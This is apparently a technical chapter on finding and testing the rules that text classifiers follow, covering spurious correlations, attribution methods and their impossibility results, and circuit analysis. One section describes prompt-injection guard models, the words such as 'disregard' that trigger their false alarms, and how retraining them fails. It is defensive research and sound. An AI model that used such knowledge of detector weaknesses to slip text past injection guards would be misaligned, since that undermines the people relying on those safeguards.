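Removing a trigger from a query can leave an odd question, such as "Athletes are not ranked?" If the classifier then changes its output, the cause may be the odd wording rather than the missing trigger. Sundararajan and colleagues raised the same problem for images with altered pixels.

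Removing words makes a text less like ordinary text. Rychener (2020), in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, compared the embeddings of ordinary texts with those of edited ones. Texts with individual words removed were at a distance of 8.6 from ordinary text, compared with 4.1 for texts with a whole sentence removed. Queries usually have only one sentence, so removing a whole sentence usually isn't an option.

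Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) narrow the objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that when replacing a word changes the output of a single trained classifier, the replacement clearly caused the change. But people expect the change to reflect what the classifier learned from its data, and on inputs unlike any in training, the output may depend largely on accidents such as the network's random initial weights. The same test on a second network trained on the same data might then give a different result.

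This problem is most serious for tests that keep only a few words. Hase and colleagues tried random sets of words on BERT networks that classify how two sentences are related, and found small sets that kept confidence, on average, at least as high as the full text did. They then trained other BERT networks on fragments as well as full texts. For these networks, the best sets from the same search left confidence about 15 percentage points lower. Evidently, an ordinary classifier can give fragments high confidence for poor reasons. A rule writer should therefore choose the triggers before the test rather than search for the words that score best.

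Training on fragments could be a remedy for someone still building a classifier, since it lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets. But it produces a different classifier, which may follow different rules, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain a classifier already in use.

The best reply is to use natural minimal pairs where possible, meaning pairs of ordinary queries that differ in only one respect. "What year was the last school established?" and "what was the last school established?" are both normal questions, but only the first asks for a date. Swapping "charles" for "james" is just as natural, so the objection hardly applies to that half of the test. What counts as natural also depends on the users. Mudrakarta and colleagues point out that people often drop small words from search queries and type "top ethnicity", so their deletions were less artificial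 than they look. They concede that their added phrases may seem unrealistic, but argue that the weaknesses are real.

Another reply is to let a language model choose the replacements. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, hide a word, ask BERT which words could fill the gap, and average the classifier's output F over the candidates w:

average output = Σ_w P(w | the other words) × F(query with w in the gap)

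The word's score is the difference between the original output and this average, measured in log-odds. In one example, a classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun." a probability of 0.979 of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered this to 0.890, which made the comma look important. One of BERT's candidate replacements, "not", lowered the probability to 0.457, but BERT gave it a likelihood of only 0.002. It therefore lowers the average by about 0.001, and the comma's score is close to zero.

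The method has a serious weakness when used to test trigger phrases. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) showed in *Double Trouble* that it assigns a near-zero score to any word that is easy to guess, however much the classifier relies on that word. BERT filled the gap in "a good ___ stone" with "stepping" 98% of the time, so the edited text was nearly always the same as the original. The score stayed near zero even after they randomised the classifier's weights. "Many" after "how" is just as easy to guess. If BERT restored it 97% of the time, the average output could move by at most 0.03, even for a classifier that relied on "many" completely. Forbidding the original word as a candidate helps, as it does with Sampling and Occlusion. The rule writer can also replace the whole phrase.

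Pham and colleagues also found no evidence that the method works better than deleting a word. In one test, they deleted the top-scoring 10% of words from film reviews and retrained the classifier. Accuracy fell to 74.6% with words chosen by deletion and to 76.2% with words chosen by BERT's replacements, so deletion had found slightly more important words. The other retraining tests showed no significant difference. Deleting a single word may not make the text unusual enough to need a replacement word, since it barely reduces a classifier's accuracy. When LIME removed many words at once, filling the gaps with BERT did improve its scores in the retraining tests.

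Kim and colleagues computed their scores by replacing words with BERT's suggestions, then judged them the same way. Pham and colleagues give this as the explanation for Kim and colleagues' better results. When they judged the same scores by deleting words instead, the scores computed by deletion came out ahead. The explanation applies to rules too, so someone who found triggers by deleting words should test them with another kind of edit, such as insertion or a swap.

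Controls are the most general way to deal with unnatural edits, because the edited query only has to be about as unnatural as its control. The control for "in not a lot of words" should be a phrase of similar length and oddness, so "tell me" is unsuitable. A language model can estimate how probable each edited query is, which lets the rule writer match trigger edits with equally improbable controls. If the trigger edits still change the class much more often than the controls do, strangeness is an unlikely explanation.

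## Telling sound rules from accidents of the training data

Judging a rule means checking both whether the classifier follows it and whether it is sound, meaning that its pattern is a good reason for the class. "How many" is a good reason to expect a number because of what the words mean. A spurious rule works only because of an accident in the training data. The rule "charles means yes/no" would be spurious even if tests with edited queries confirmed that a classifier follows it.

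A rule learned from an accident of the training data can match the correct labels as well as a sound rule does if the labelled queries come from the same source as the training data. In an invented example, a shop trains an intent classifier on queries from April, when a voucher called SPRING was broken. Of 300 queries containing "spring", 290 asked for a refund, so the rule "spring means refund" agreed with the correct labels 97% of the time. In September, 80 queries contain "spring", mostly about mattresses. The classifier labels 76 of them as refund requests, but only 12 of the 80 are. The rule still describes the classifier with 95% precision, but it gives the correct label for only 15% of the queries.

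### Comparing datasets and replacing words

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, automated much of this comparison. They called a word genuine if it causally affects the correct label, and spurious if it only correlates with the label. Their main classifiers were BERT networks that labelled reviews as positive or negative, and their method had three steps:

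1. They collected the words on which the network seemed to rely, using the average attention that its final layer gave to each word. They subtracted λ/log(1 + c) from each word's score, where c is the word's count and λ sets the size of the penalty for rare words.
2. They compared each word's importance on two datasets for the same task. "Great" should matter in reviews of both films and restaurants, but "Spielberg" only in reviews of films.
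3. They replaced each remaining suspect with words of similar meaning and measured how much accuracy changed. If it barely changed, they removed the word from the list of suspects.

The third step handles words like "delicious", which matters only in restaurant reviews but is a good reason to call one positive. In reviews of kitchen products, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed one prediction from negative to positive, so "bread" stayed on the list.

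Three people then judged whether each suspect word really determined the sentiment of the sentences containing it. The table shows the share of the 50 top-ranked words that they considered spurious.

| Reviews | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Restaurants and other businesses | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The method's results still need checking, since two thirds of the terms on its final list for film reviews were false alarms. It did best on kitchen products, where it flagged mostly brand and product names such as "Cuisinart". Attention is a questionable measure of importance, but integrated gradients gave similar results (34% for films and 60% for businesses).

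Wang and colleagues also tried the method on biographies of surgeons and physicians, in a dataset that other researchers had altered to make gender a strong clue to the occupation. The method's 50 most suspect words included nine of 12 gendered words that the classifier should not have used.

Comparing datasets requires a second dataset with the same classes, and it misses any accident that both datasets share. Replacing words with synonyms can also mislead. If a classifier treated both "film" and "movie" as signs of a bad review, swapping one for the other would leave the prediction unchanged, and the rule would look sound. A rare synonym could make a sound rule look accidental, because the prediction might change only because the synonym seldom appeared in the training data. The test shows whether the classifier depends on a particular word or on its meaning, but a person still has to decide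 whether that meaning is relevant to the class.

### How a spurious word gains its influence

In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared RoBERTa, a general language network, before and after fine-tuning, the stage in which it learns a specific task. They selected Amazon reviews so that every review containing "book" was positive and every review containing "movie" was negative. The words closest to "movie" in RoBERTa's internal representation included "film" and "music" before fine-tuning, and "flawed" and "disappointing" afterwards.

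Chew and colleagues measured this shift by comparing how positive a reference classifier scored a word's 100 nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning. "Movie" scored 67.4, while "film", which they had not tied to either class, scored 0.03. This method doesn't require a second dataset from another domain. However, the reference classifier was trained on reviews without the planted bias, and someone with only biased data would not have such a classifier.

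Eshuijs and colleagues planted actors' names in film reviews and traced the resulting shortcut to particular attention heads. They first varied how often the names appeared, and found that names in only 0.1% of the training reviews had a significant effect on GPT-2. At 1%, the network misclassified every review that contained the actor associated with the opposite class. Accuracy on these mismatched reviews still fell by four percentage points when the frequency was 0.1% and only 80% of an actor's reviews were in one class. A rare and imperfect pattern can therefore be worth investigating.

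To locate the shortcut, the researchers ran the network on 200 positive reviews, once with the name of the actor tied to negative reviews and once with a neutral name of the same length. They copied the activity of one component at a time from the neutral run into the run with the actor's name and measured the change in the difference between the two labels' logits. Three attention heads in late layers had the largest direct effects, and head 2 in layer 11 had the largest of the three. An early layer that processes each word separately supplied information about the name, and the heads carried it to the position where the network chooses a label.

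They then reversed the test by giving the network a random name and copying in only this pathway's activity from the run with the planted name. Accuracy on positive reviews fell by 11.0 points, compared with 19.5 when the planted name itself was present, so the pathway explains a little over half of the planted name's effect. This result is good causal evidence about how the network follows the rule, but Eshuijs and colleagues could call the rule spurious only because they had planted it.

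### Suspicious words in harmless prompts

Classifiers that screen prompts can also learn spurious rules. Some, often called guard models, detect prompt injection, text that tries to override a language model's instructions. The word "ignore" is common in such text, but a programmer may also ask whether it is safe to ignore a warning. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced the NotInject test to measure false alarms on harmless prompts like this.

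Researchers ranked words by frequency in attacks and in ordinary prompts, and picked those that ranked much higher in attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words, which left 113. The language model then wrote 113 harmless prompts with one of these words, 113 with two and 113 with three, and people checked the results. Because the prompts are all harmless, any that a guard flags is a false alarm. The four openly available guards in the original comparison each classified fewer than 60% of the prompts correctly.

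By September 2026, results on NotInject varied widely between guards. Lek, Mălan and colleagues tested their own LLaDA-Guard and seven other guards in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026). Granite Guardian flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one suspicious word, 5.31% of those with two and 10.62% of those with three. LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma flagged none of the prompts. These guards screen for unsafe content in general, so their rates are not directly comparable with those of the 2024 injection detectors.

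Granite's increase fits a rule in which each suspicious word adds some evidence. But the percentages represent only 2, 6 and 12 prompts, and the three groups contain different prompts, so other differences between them may contribute to the increase. Adding one word at a time to the same prompt would be a better test. A false-alarm rate of zero doesn't by itself show that a guard works well, because a guard that flags almost nothing will raise few false alarms. On benchmarks that include unsafe text, LLaDA-Guard had an average F1 score of 84.9 out of 100, while two of the three sizes of ShieldGemma scored only about 35.

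NotInject counts false alarms but doesn't identify the words that cause them. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) could identify such words for one detector, a linear model over single words and word pairs, because each word has a readable weight. "Disregard" had a weight of 5.18 towards "attack", "system" 5.11 and "instructions" 4.53. Words about overriding instructions also appeared in 22.7% of 872 harmless prompts on security and related topics from public collections, and the linear model flagged 46.2% of all 872.

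Two transformers, DistilBERT and DeBERTa, made similar mistakes on the same prompts, flagging 46.1% and 31.4% of them respectively. Shire and Kim hypothesize that the models rely on the same words, but did not show this. The form of a prompt seems to matter too. DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of the prompts that contained explicit instructions such as "act as a", compared with 24.7% of the rest. Showing that DeBERTa follows the rule "disregard means attack" would require changing that word in otherwise identical prompts.

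### Human judgement and its errors

People have to decide whether a cue is a good reason, and they don't always agree. Wang and colleagues' annotators had an agreement score of 0.72, where 1 is perfect. Agreement seems to depend on how precisely the question is worded. Two annotators of PIDS-Bench prompts agreed in 199 of 200 cases on whether a prompt was harmless, but in only 75.5% on whether it was related to security.

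A cue that looks strange can still be valid. Wang and colleagues' annotators judged "watering" to be spurious in reviews of restaurants and other businesses, but it probably comes mostly from "mouth-watering", which is strong evidence of a positive review. If so, the mistake was to judge the word without its phrase. In PIDS-Bench, "you" was among the linear model's strongest signs of an attack. That looks like an accident, though it may be partly sound if attacks address the language model more often than other prompts do.

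Plausible cues are more dangerous because reviewers are less likely to question them. For example, "disregard" is a plausible sign of an attack, but it also appears when people discuss attacks or ask how to prevent them. Reviewers would miss this if they read only the queries that support the rule, so they should also see matching queries from other classes. It also helps to judge the rule before seeing its attribution scores, because it is easy to invent a justification for a word once the classifier appears to use it.

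Soundness also depends on what the classifier is for. A rating such as "4/10" is strong evidence of a reviewer's opinion, but a poor cue for a classifier that will run on reviews without ratings. Because most surgeons are men, the word "he" may help predict that occupation even on new data, but it is still not an acceptable reason to classify someone as a surgeon.

### What to do with each kind of rule

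| What the checks show | What to do |
|---|---|
| The classifier follows the rule, and the rule is sound | Keep it, or copy it into a rule-based system |
| The classifier follows the rule, but the rule is spurious | Collect counterexamples and retrain |
| The rule reflects mistakes in the labels | Correct the labels, then retrain |
| The rule is sound, but the classifier does not follow it | Use it in a rule-based system if it helps, but leave it out of the description of the classifier |

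A rule needs testing again before it goes into a rule-based system, because no other evidence in the query will outweigh it there. Shire and Kim also tried a detector made of hand-written patterns. It raised no false alarms on the ordinary test prompts but flagged 22.9% of the full set of 1,472 harmless prompts, which included 600 they wrote to resemble attacks.

Counterexamples are queries that match the pattern but belong to another class. For "charles", they would include questions about people called Charles that ask for numbers, dates and places. To find words that needed counterexamples, Li and Liu gave their trained guard every item in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word cannot be an attack, so any word the guard flagged was suspect. They had a language model write 1,000 harmless prompts containing these words and retrained the guard on them. Its average accuracy on ordinary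 prompts, attacks and NotInject was over 83%, well above that of the other open guards. But they produced the new training prompts in much the same way as the test prompts, which probably made the test easier.

Label errors need a different fix. Suppose one group of annotators labelled questions about years as "number" and another labelled them as "date". The classifier might then learn to predict "number" from words that happened to be common in the first group's questions. Adding more questions with inconsistent labels would not help. Reading a sample of the training queries that match a suspect rule, along with their labels, is a quick way to find such problems before retraining.

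Another option is to hide the spurious words during training. When Wang and colleagues did this for kitchen reviews, the classifier's accuracy on film reviews rose only from 71.5% to 72.8%. In the biographies, the gap in accuracy between men and women shrank from 5.5 points to 0.9, but this was because accuracy for women fell from 99.5% to 92.4%, while accuracy for men also fell slightly.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, hid words more selectively. They used integrated gradients to find the most important words in each text, and trained a second network to predict the label from those words alone. The more confident that network was, the more often they masked the words. They then trained the main classifier to give similar predictions with and without the masking. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Networks often predict that it does when the sentences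 share words, even for pairs like "the judge thanked the lawyer" and "the lawyer thanked the judge". On a test made of pairs with shared words, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.6%, with no loss on ordinary pairs. Always masking the important words raised it only to 67.4%, perhaps because some of those words were genuine evidence for the label.

To remove the shortcut without retraining the model, Eshuijs and colleagues switched off the attention heads that carried it. A mismatched actor then lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points, down from 30, and accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point. Most of the remaining loss came from negative reviews that named the actor associated with positive reviews, where accuracy was still about 11 points lower. They caution that other heads can compensate for those switched off, and they tested only actors' names.

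### Whether retraining removes the rule

A retrained classifier may handle the counterexamples correctly and still follow the old rule elsewhere. Shire and Kim retrained their two transformers with 419 additional harmless prompts that contained security-related language. The table shows the percentage of harmless test prompts that each transformer flagged before and after retraining.

| Test prompts | DeBERTa before | DeBERTa after | DistilBERT before | DistilBERT after |
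|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written for the test | 48.1 | 0.1 | 48.4 | 1.2 |
| From public collections | 31.4 | 31.0 | 46.1 | 39.0 |

The problem appeared solved when DeBERTa was tested on prompts like the new training examples, but almost nothing had changed on prompts from public collections. DistilBERT's improvement on the public prompts was too inconsistent across five training runs to be statistically clear. Varying the number of additional prompts from 100 to 419 made no systematic difference to either network. The transformers apparently learned to recognise the style of the new prompts without learning that the suspicious language can be harmless in general. Counterexamples from real users might work better, but Shire and Kim did not test this.

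A network can also keep encoding a shortcut after retraining has made its answers less dependent on it. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, studied networks retrained by other methods to depend less on shared words. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell from a network's internal activity whether all the words of the second sentence also appeared in the first. One method raised the network's accuracy from 38.9% to 75.3% on pairs where the shared words were misleading, while the probe's accuracy rose from 88.8% to 93.6%. In general, the shortcut was easier to detect in the activity of networks whose answers relied on it less. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) reports the same pattern for three retraining methods.

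These results show that better answers are no evidence that a network has stopped encoding the cue. They don't prove that the networks still follow the old rule, because a probe cannot distinguish information that a network uses from information that is merely present, and a network may have to detect that two sentences share words to discount the overlap. If someone later retrains the network on data with the same accident, the rule could plausibly return.

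Researchers also dispute where in the network to make the repair. Some argue that retraining only the last layer on balanced data is enough. Chew and colleagues disagree, because fine-tuning had already moved "movie" next to words like "disappointing" in the layers below. They instead penalised changes to the original language network during fine-tuning, which lowered the score for "movie" from 67.4 to 2.3 in one version and 4.8 in another. This may prevent a spurious rule from forming, but it requires retraining the classifier from the original network.

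After any repair to a rule, the rule writer should repeat the swaps and insertions that first confirmed it, using queries from a different source than the counterexamples. The writer should compare the logits as well as the classes.

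## What behaviour cannot reveal about a classifier's rules

A rule can pass every test on held-out queries, swaps and insertions and still be wrong about untested queries. Even a rule that is right about every query can misdescribe how the network reaches its answers. Some of these limits follow from logic or have mathematical proofs. Others depend on the classifier or the person reading the rules, and experiments can show how serious they are.

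### Finite evidence

If two rule sets give the same class to every query in a log, we can't tell from the log which of them describes the classifier. Suppose that ten plausible phrases, such as "what proportion", never occur in the log, and that each could indicate either NUMERIC or not NUMERIC. There are then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rule sets that classify every logged query identically but differ on the missing phrases. A larger log would leave out fewer phrases, but no log can cover every possible query, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10³⁶ sequences of nine words.

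If a rule set agrees with the classifier on all of 1,000 randomly chosen queries, one can be 95% confident that it disagrees on no more than 0.3% of queries from the same source. This bound holds for any classifier, but it applies only to queries from that source.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, measured what can happen on inputs from outside the original source. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of brackets where each closing bracket must match the latest unclosed one, so "([])" is valid and "([)]" is not. The 200,000 training strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The test was to predict closing brackets at least ten positions after their matching opening brackets.

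The researchers then simplified the second layer, which searches back for the matching bracket, by compressing the vectors that control this search to as few as four dimensions. On new strings with familiar bracket patterns, the simplified network matched the original's predictions almost 100% of the time. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified network's predictions differed from it considerably. The compression had apparently kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer details needed for new patterns.

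Simplification can also make a network look better than it is. In another version, the second layer attended only to the highest-scoring bracket. That version matched the original on every test except the one with deeper nesting, where the original was about 75% accurate and the simplified version did slightly better.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer networks trained on Java to predict the next character of code. When they simplified one attention head at a time, agreement with the original network was lower for JavaScript, PHP and Go than for Java. The worst case was a head that seems to help copy words from earlier in the code. Simplifying it reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages. Java code with deeper nesting showed no clear gap.

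The networks were small, and the simplified versions were altered networks rather than lists of rules. But one of the methods, which sorts internal states into clusters, resembles an older way of extracting rules from neural networks, and it showed the same gap on the bracket strings. A rule set's fidelity on one log is therefore weak evidence about its fidelity on another. Fidelity is worth measuring separately on queries from a different month, product or group of users.

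Well-chosen queries also help much more than random ones. If each of the ten missing phrases has the same effect wherever it appears, ten new queries, one per phrase, would reduce the 1,024 rule sets to one. But it is hard to think of the phrases and to know whether their effects are the same everywhere.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

More queries don't help if the attribution method used to interpret them discards the information needed to extract a rule. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this can happen with any method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output. It is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, every feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole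 model.

The theorem concerns what happens to the output when one feature changes within some range around its current value. It has three conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously within that range.
- The baseline lies at least partly outside the range.
- The possible models include ones that behave in any chosen way inside the range and follow simple straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

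A hypothetical network with one feature, x, shows how attributions can fail. Suppose it outputs 0.2 at the baseline, x = 0, and 0.8 at the input, x = 1. Completeness fixes the score for x at 0.6, the difference between the two outputs. At x = 1, the output could be rising, flat, or falling from a peak of 0.9 just before. The score is 0.6 in all three cases, so it can't show whether increasing x would raise the output. Adding features doesn't help, because the model might ignore all of them except x, and linearity would then give x the same score.

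To state the result generally, suppose someone uses the attribution to decide between two behaviours, such as rising and falling. Sensitivity is the probability of recognising the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability of not reporting it when the first is present. Taking the worst case over all the possible models,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no decision based on the attribution has a better guarantee than a coin toss.

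A worst case could be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For functions of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a bell curve, they proved that under certain conditions the score has the opposite sign to the slope 25% to 50% of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used attributions to judge whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but on images every method was comparable to guessing.

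None of these experiments used text, where the evidence is more mixed. Integrated gradients found every planted token in Bastings and colleagues' LSTM. Xie made small edits to sentences and checked whether attributions identified the internal features that had changed. A changed feature outranked an unchanged one with a probability of 0.792 when the edit added an opinionated clause, but 0.520, barely above chance, when it deleted the only opinionated word.

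The theorem's relevance to words depends on whether we ask about removing a word or swapping it for another. If a query had only one word, completeness would give the exact effect of removing it. But thousands of words could fill the same position, and Bilodeau and colleagues state that their proof extends to discrete inputs with more than a few values. The theorem therefore seems to apply to swaps, such as "james" for "charles".

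Running the model directly on the question of interest avoids the problem. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse the task of finding out whether an output changes by at least ε when a feature changes by up to δ, assuming that the output never changes faster than L times the feature. Their test tries n random values of the feature. It never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

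1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a probability of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. Ten features need roughly 20,000 runs for a probability over 90%, which takes 48 seconds at RoBERTa's speed.

Swapping words is simpler still. Trying 500 first names in one question takes 500 runs and shows exactly which of those names change the class. But someone must first decide which words to test. Attributions are still useful for suggesting them, and the theorem gives no reason to avoid that use.

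A different theorem, from *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), concerns retraining. If two correlated features play equal roles in the data, any model that ranks the first above the second has an equally accurate counterpart with the ranking reversed. In the paper's simulations, the order of two equally important features flipped close to half the time. So if "how" and "many" are nearly interchangeable in the training queries, their order in an aggregated list may be due to chance in one training run. A rule set needs rechecking whenever the classifier is retrained, even on the same data.

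### Behaviour and mechanism

Integrated gradients gives identical scores to networks with identical outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues count this as a virtue, but it also means that rules based on those scores describe what a network computes, not how. One network might detect "how many" as a unit, while another detects the two words separately and combines them later. If their outputs always match, neither queries nor integrated gradients can distinguish them.

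This can matter to someone who plans to retrain the network or switch off some of its attention heads, because these changes act on its internal parts, and two networks with identical outputs could respond to them quite differently. It doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict the classifier's answers.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reading the weights would settle the question, using networks so small that the possible explanations can be listed. Its main example computes exclusive or with two hidden layers of three neurons each. Apart from some added noise, the task has only four combinations of inputs, so the network's behaviour is completely known.

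They first looked for circuits, which are subsets of a network's neurons and connections that reproduce its behaviour by themselves, and found 85 that were perfectly accurate. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activity. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each.

They also worked in the opposite direction, choosing an algorithm and then searching for its steps inside the network. A match counted as perfect if changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect as changing the corresponding neurons. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. In all, the network had more than 45,000 explanations that met the field's usual standards, and most of them were incompatible with one another.

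As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks. This gives some hope for large models, which have to do many things with the same neurons.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't always settle which rules a classifier uses, because two explanations can be equally simple. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a symmetry of the model exchanges two minimal explanations. Causal tests aren't enough by themselves either. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently complicated mapping can match an algorithm to a network perfectly, so a match is informative only if the researcher has restricted the mappings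 in advance.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation need not be unique if it helps people predict and control the network. Another reply is that many circuits may be different descriptions of one mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found evidence for this in five Pythia language models. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, such as by predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers varied how common the tokens were and extracted 75 circuits.

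Circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but connections found with one kind of token also improved performance on the others. A core shared by most of the conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. To check their tests, the researchers trained small networks to use two rules that relied on different components, and the tests detected the difference.

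Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the analysis instead of the tokens and reached a less comforting result. The task was for GPT-2 small to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings from published software, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A fixed procedure then turned each circuit into a short statement about how the model works, like one a company might file with a regulator.

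Two analyses chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) attributed it to late layers. Differences in circuit size explained part of the disagreement, but among circuits of equal size, the choice between early, middle and late layers still differed 27.1% of the time. The circuits also behaved differently from one another, so they weren't just different descriptions of one mechanism.

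These two results are compatible. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one method of finding circuits throughout, while Mahale varied the method, the way of disabling components and the measure of success. Together, the results suggest that a circuit can be a fair account of a network's computation, but that a single analysis is not enough to show that it is.

A model's confidence may also affect whether separate sets of neurons can each change its answer. The interpretability company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from a language model, which then answered "Simba" instead of "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studied similar questions in three smaller models, using groups of 12 neurons and testing all 4,096 subsets of each group. Overwriting the whole group with its activity from a related question changed the model's preferred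 answer in 28 of 32 cases, while overwriting random neurons never did. Two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer in 13 of 15 cases where the model had been less confident, but in only 4 of 13 where it had been more confident. Yavuz chose the cutoff between less and more confident after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how a test of this kind of explanation can mislead. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' activity with values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model needed the signal, but it apparently had nothing to do with any particular city. The first result alone could have been mistaken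 for evidence that the neurons held knowledge of capitals. In queries, replacing a word with another word, rather than a blank, guards against the same mistake.

Reading weights can still suggest rules that a list of trigger words would miss, as when Friedman and colleagues found absence rules in attention heads. Rules found this way need the same tests on edited queries as any others.

### Rules or similarity to training examples

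A classifier might label a new query by its overall resemblance to training queries rather than by anything like a short rule. The phrase "how many" would then matter only as one of many points of similarity. A rule set could fit the log well but fail on queries where the right trigger is surrounded by unfamiliar wording.

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, adapted a test from psychology to distinguish rule-based from exemplar-based learners. They define a rule-based learner as one that uses as few features as it needs to separate the classes, and an exemplar-based learner as one that uses many or all of the features an input shares with training examples. They train the same kind of network on different selections of data, then test each network on a combination of features absent from its training data.

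In their text experiment, the classes were positive and negative film reviews. The irrelevant feature was the word "film", which occurs in about half of all reviews and is equally common in both classes. They trained small LSTMs on the three selections below and tested them on reviews from class A that contained "film".

| Training reviews from class A | Training reviews from class B | Accuracy on class A reviews with "film" |
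|---|---|---|
| None with "film" | None with "film" | 84% |
| None with "film" | Half with "film" | 30.1% |
| None with "film" | All with "film" | 19.7% |

In the second row, class B contains reviews both with and without "film", so the word is not needed to separate the classes. A rule learned from the first row's selection would still work unchanged, so a rule-based learner should score about the same in both rows, but accuracy fell by 54 points from the first row to the second. In the third row, the word and the sentiment predicted the class equally well, and the networks mostly relied on the word.

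The networks in the second row may have learned a spurious rule, "film means class B", because the word correlates with the class in that selection. Dasgupta and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data and photographs of faces by building other training sets with the same correlation but different combinations of features. Accuracy was then much closer to that of networks that had never seen the irrelevant feature, so the correlation alone doesn't explain the drop in those cases. They don't report this check for the film reviews, so a spurious rule could still explain the drop there.

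The test measures how much a network uses features that it could do without. This also doesn't show that the network looks up individual training examples, but it is probably more useful to a rule writer, because the more such features a classifier uses, the more conditions its rules will need.

Later work suggests that whether a model generalizes by rules or by similarity depends on where it gets its information. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) reports that transformers trained on artificial data followed rules when they used what they had learned in training, but relied almost entirely on similarity when they used examples in the prompt. Language models with ordinary pretraining were surprisingly rule-based even when they used examples in the prompt, and larger models were more rule-based than smaller ones. A large language model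 that classifies queries from a few examples in its prompt may therefore be easier to describe with rules than a small one.

The task and the training also matter. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) treats transformers' ordinary arithmetic as case-based and tries to make it rule-based by training language models to recite and follow each step of a written rule. After as few as 100 training examples, models trained this way on additions of one to five digits could add numbers of up to 12 digits. Most query classifiers have no written steps to follow, so this result doesn't directly apply to them.

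Dasgupta and colleagues' test requires training new networks, which someone studying a finished classifier often can't do. A rough substitute is to keep the trigger fixed and vary the rest of the query. For example, one could group queries containing "how many" by how closely they resemble the nearest training query, then measure the rule's precision in each group. If precision is 98% among close matches and 70% among distant ones, the rule leaves out something the classifier uses. The rule may still be good enough for familiar queries.

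### Patterns that hold for one dataset

People easily find patterns, even in material that has no single meaning. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this when trying to work out what individual BERT neurons respond to. For each neuron, they looked for something common to the ten sentences that activated it most strongly.

Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to those about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia sentences from a question-answering dataset, it seemed to respond to historical events, or to sentences that begin with a date. In novels, the sentences that activated it most described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had looked at only one of these collections would have had a clear and convincing explanation of the neuron.

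The researchers then examined 25 neurons more carefully, along with 33 random directions (arbitrary weighted combinations of neurons) and 29 random sets of ten sentences. Two people judged each set without knowing how it had been chosen. Both found a pattern for 80% of the neurons and 82% of the random directions, but for only 14% of the random sets. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text.

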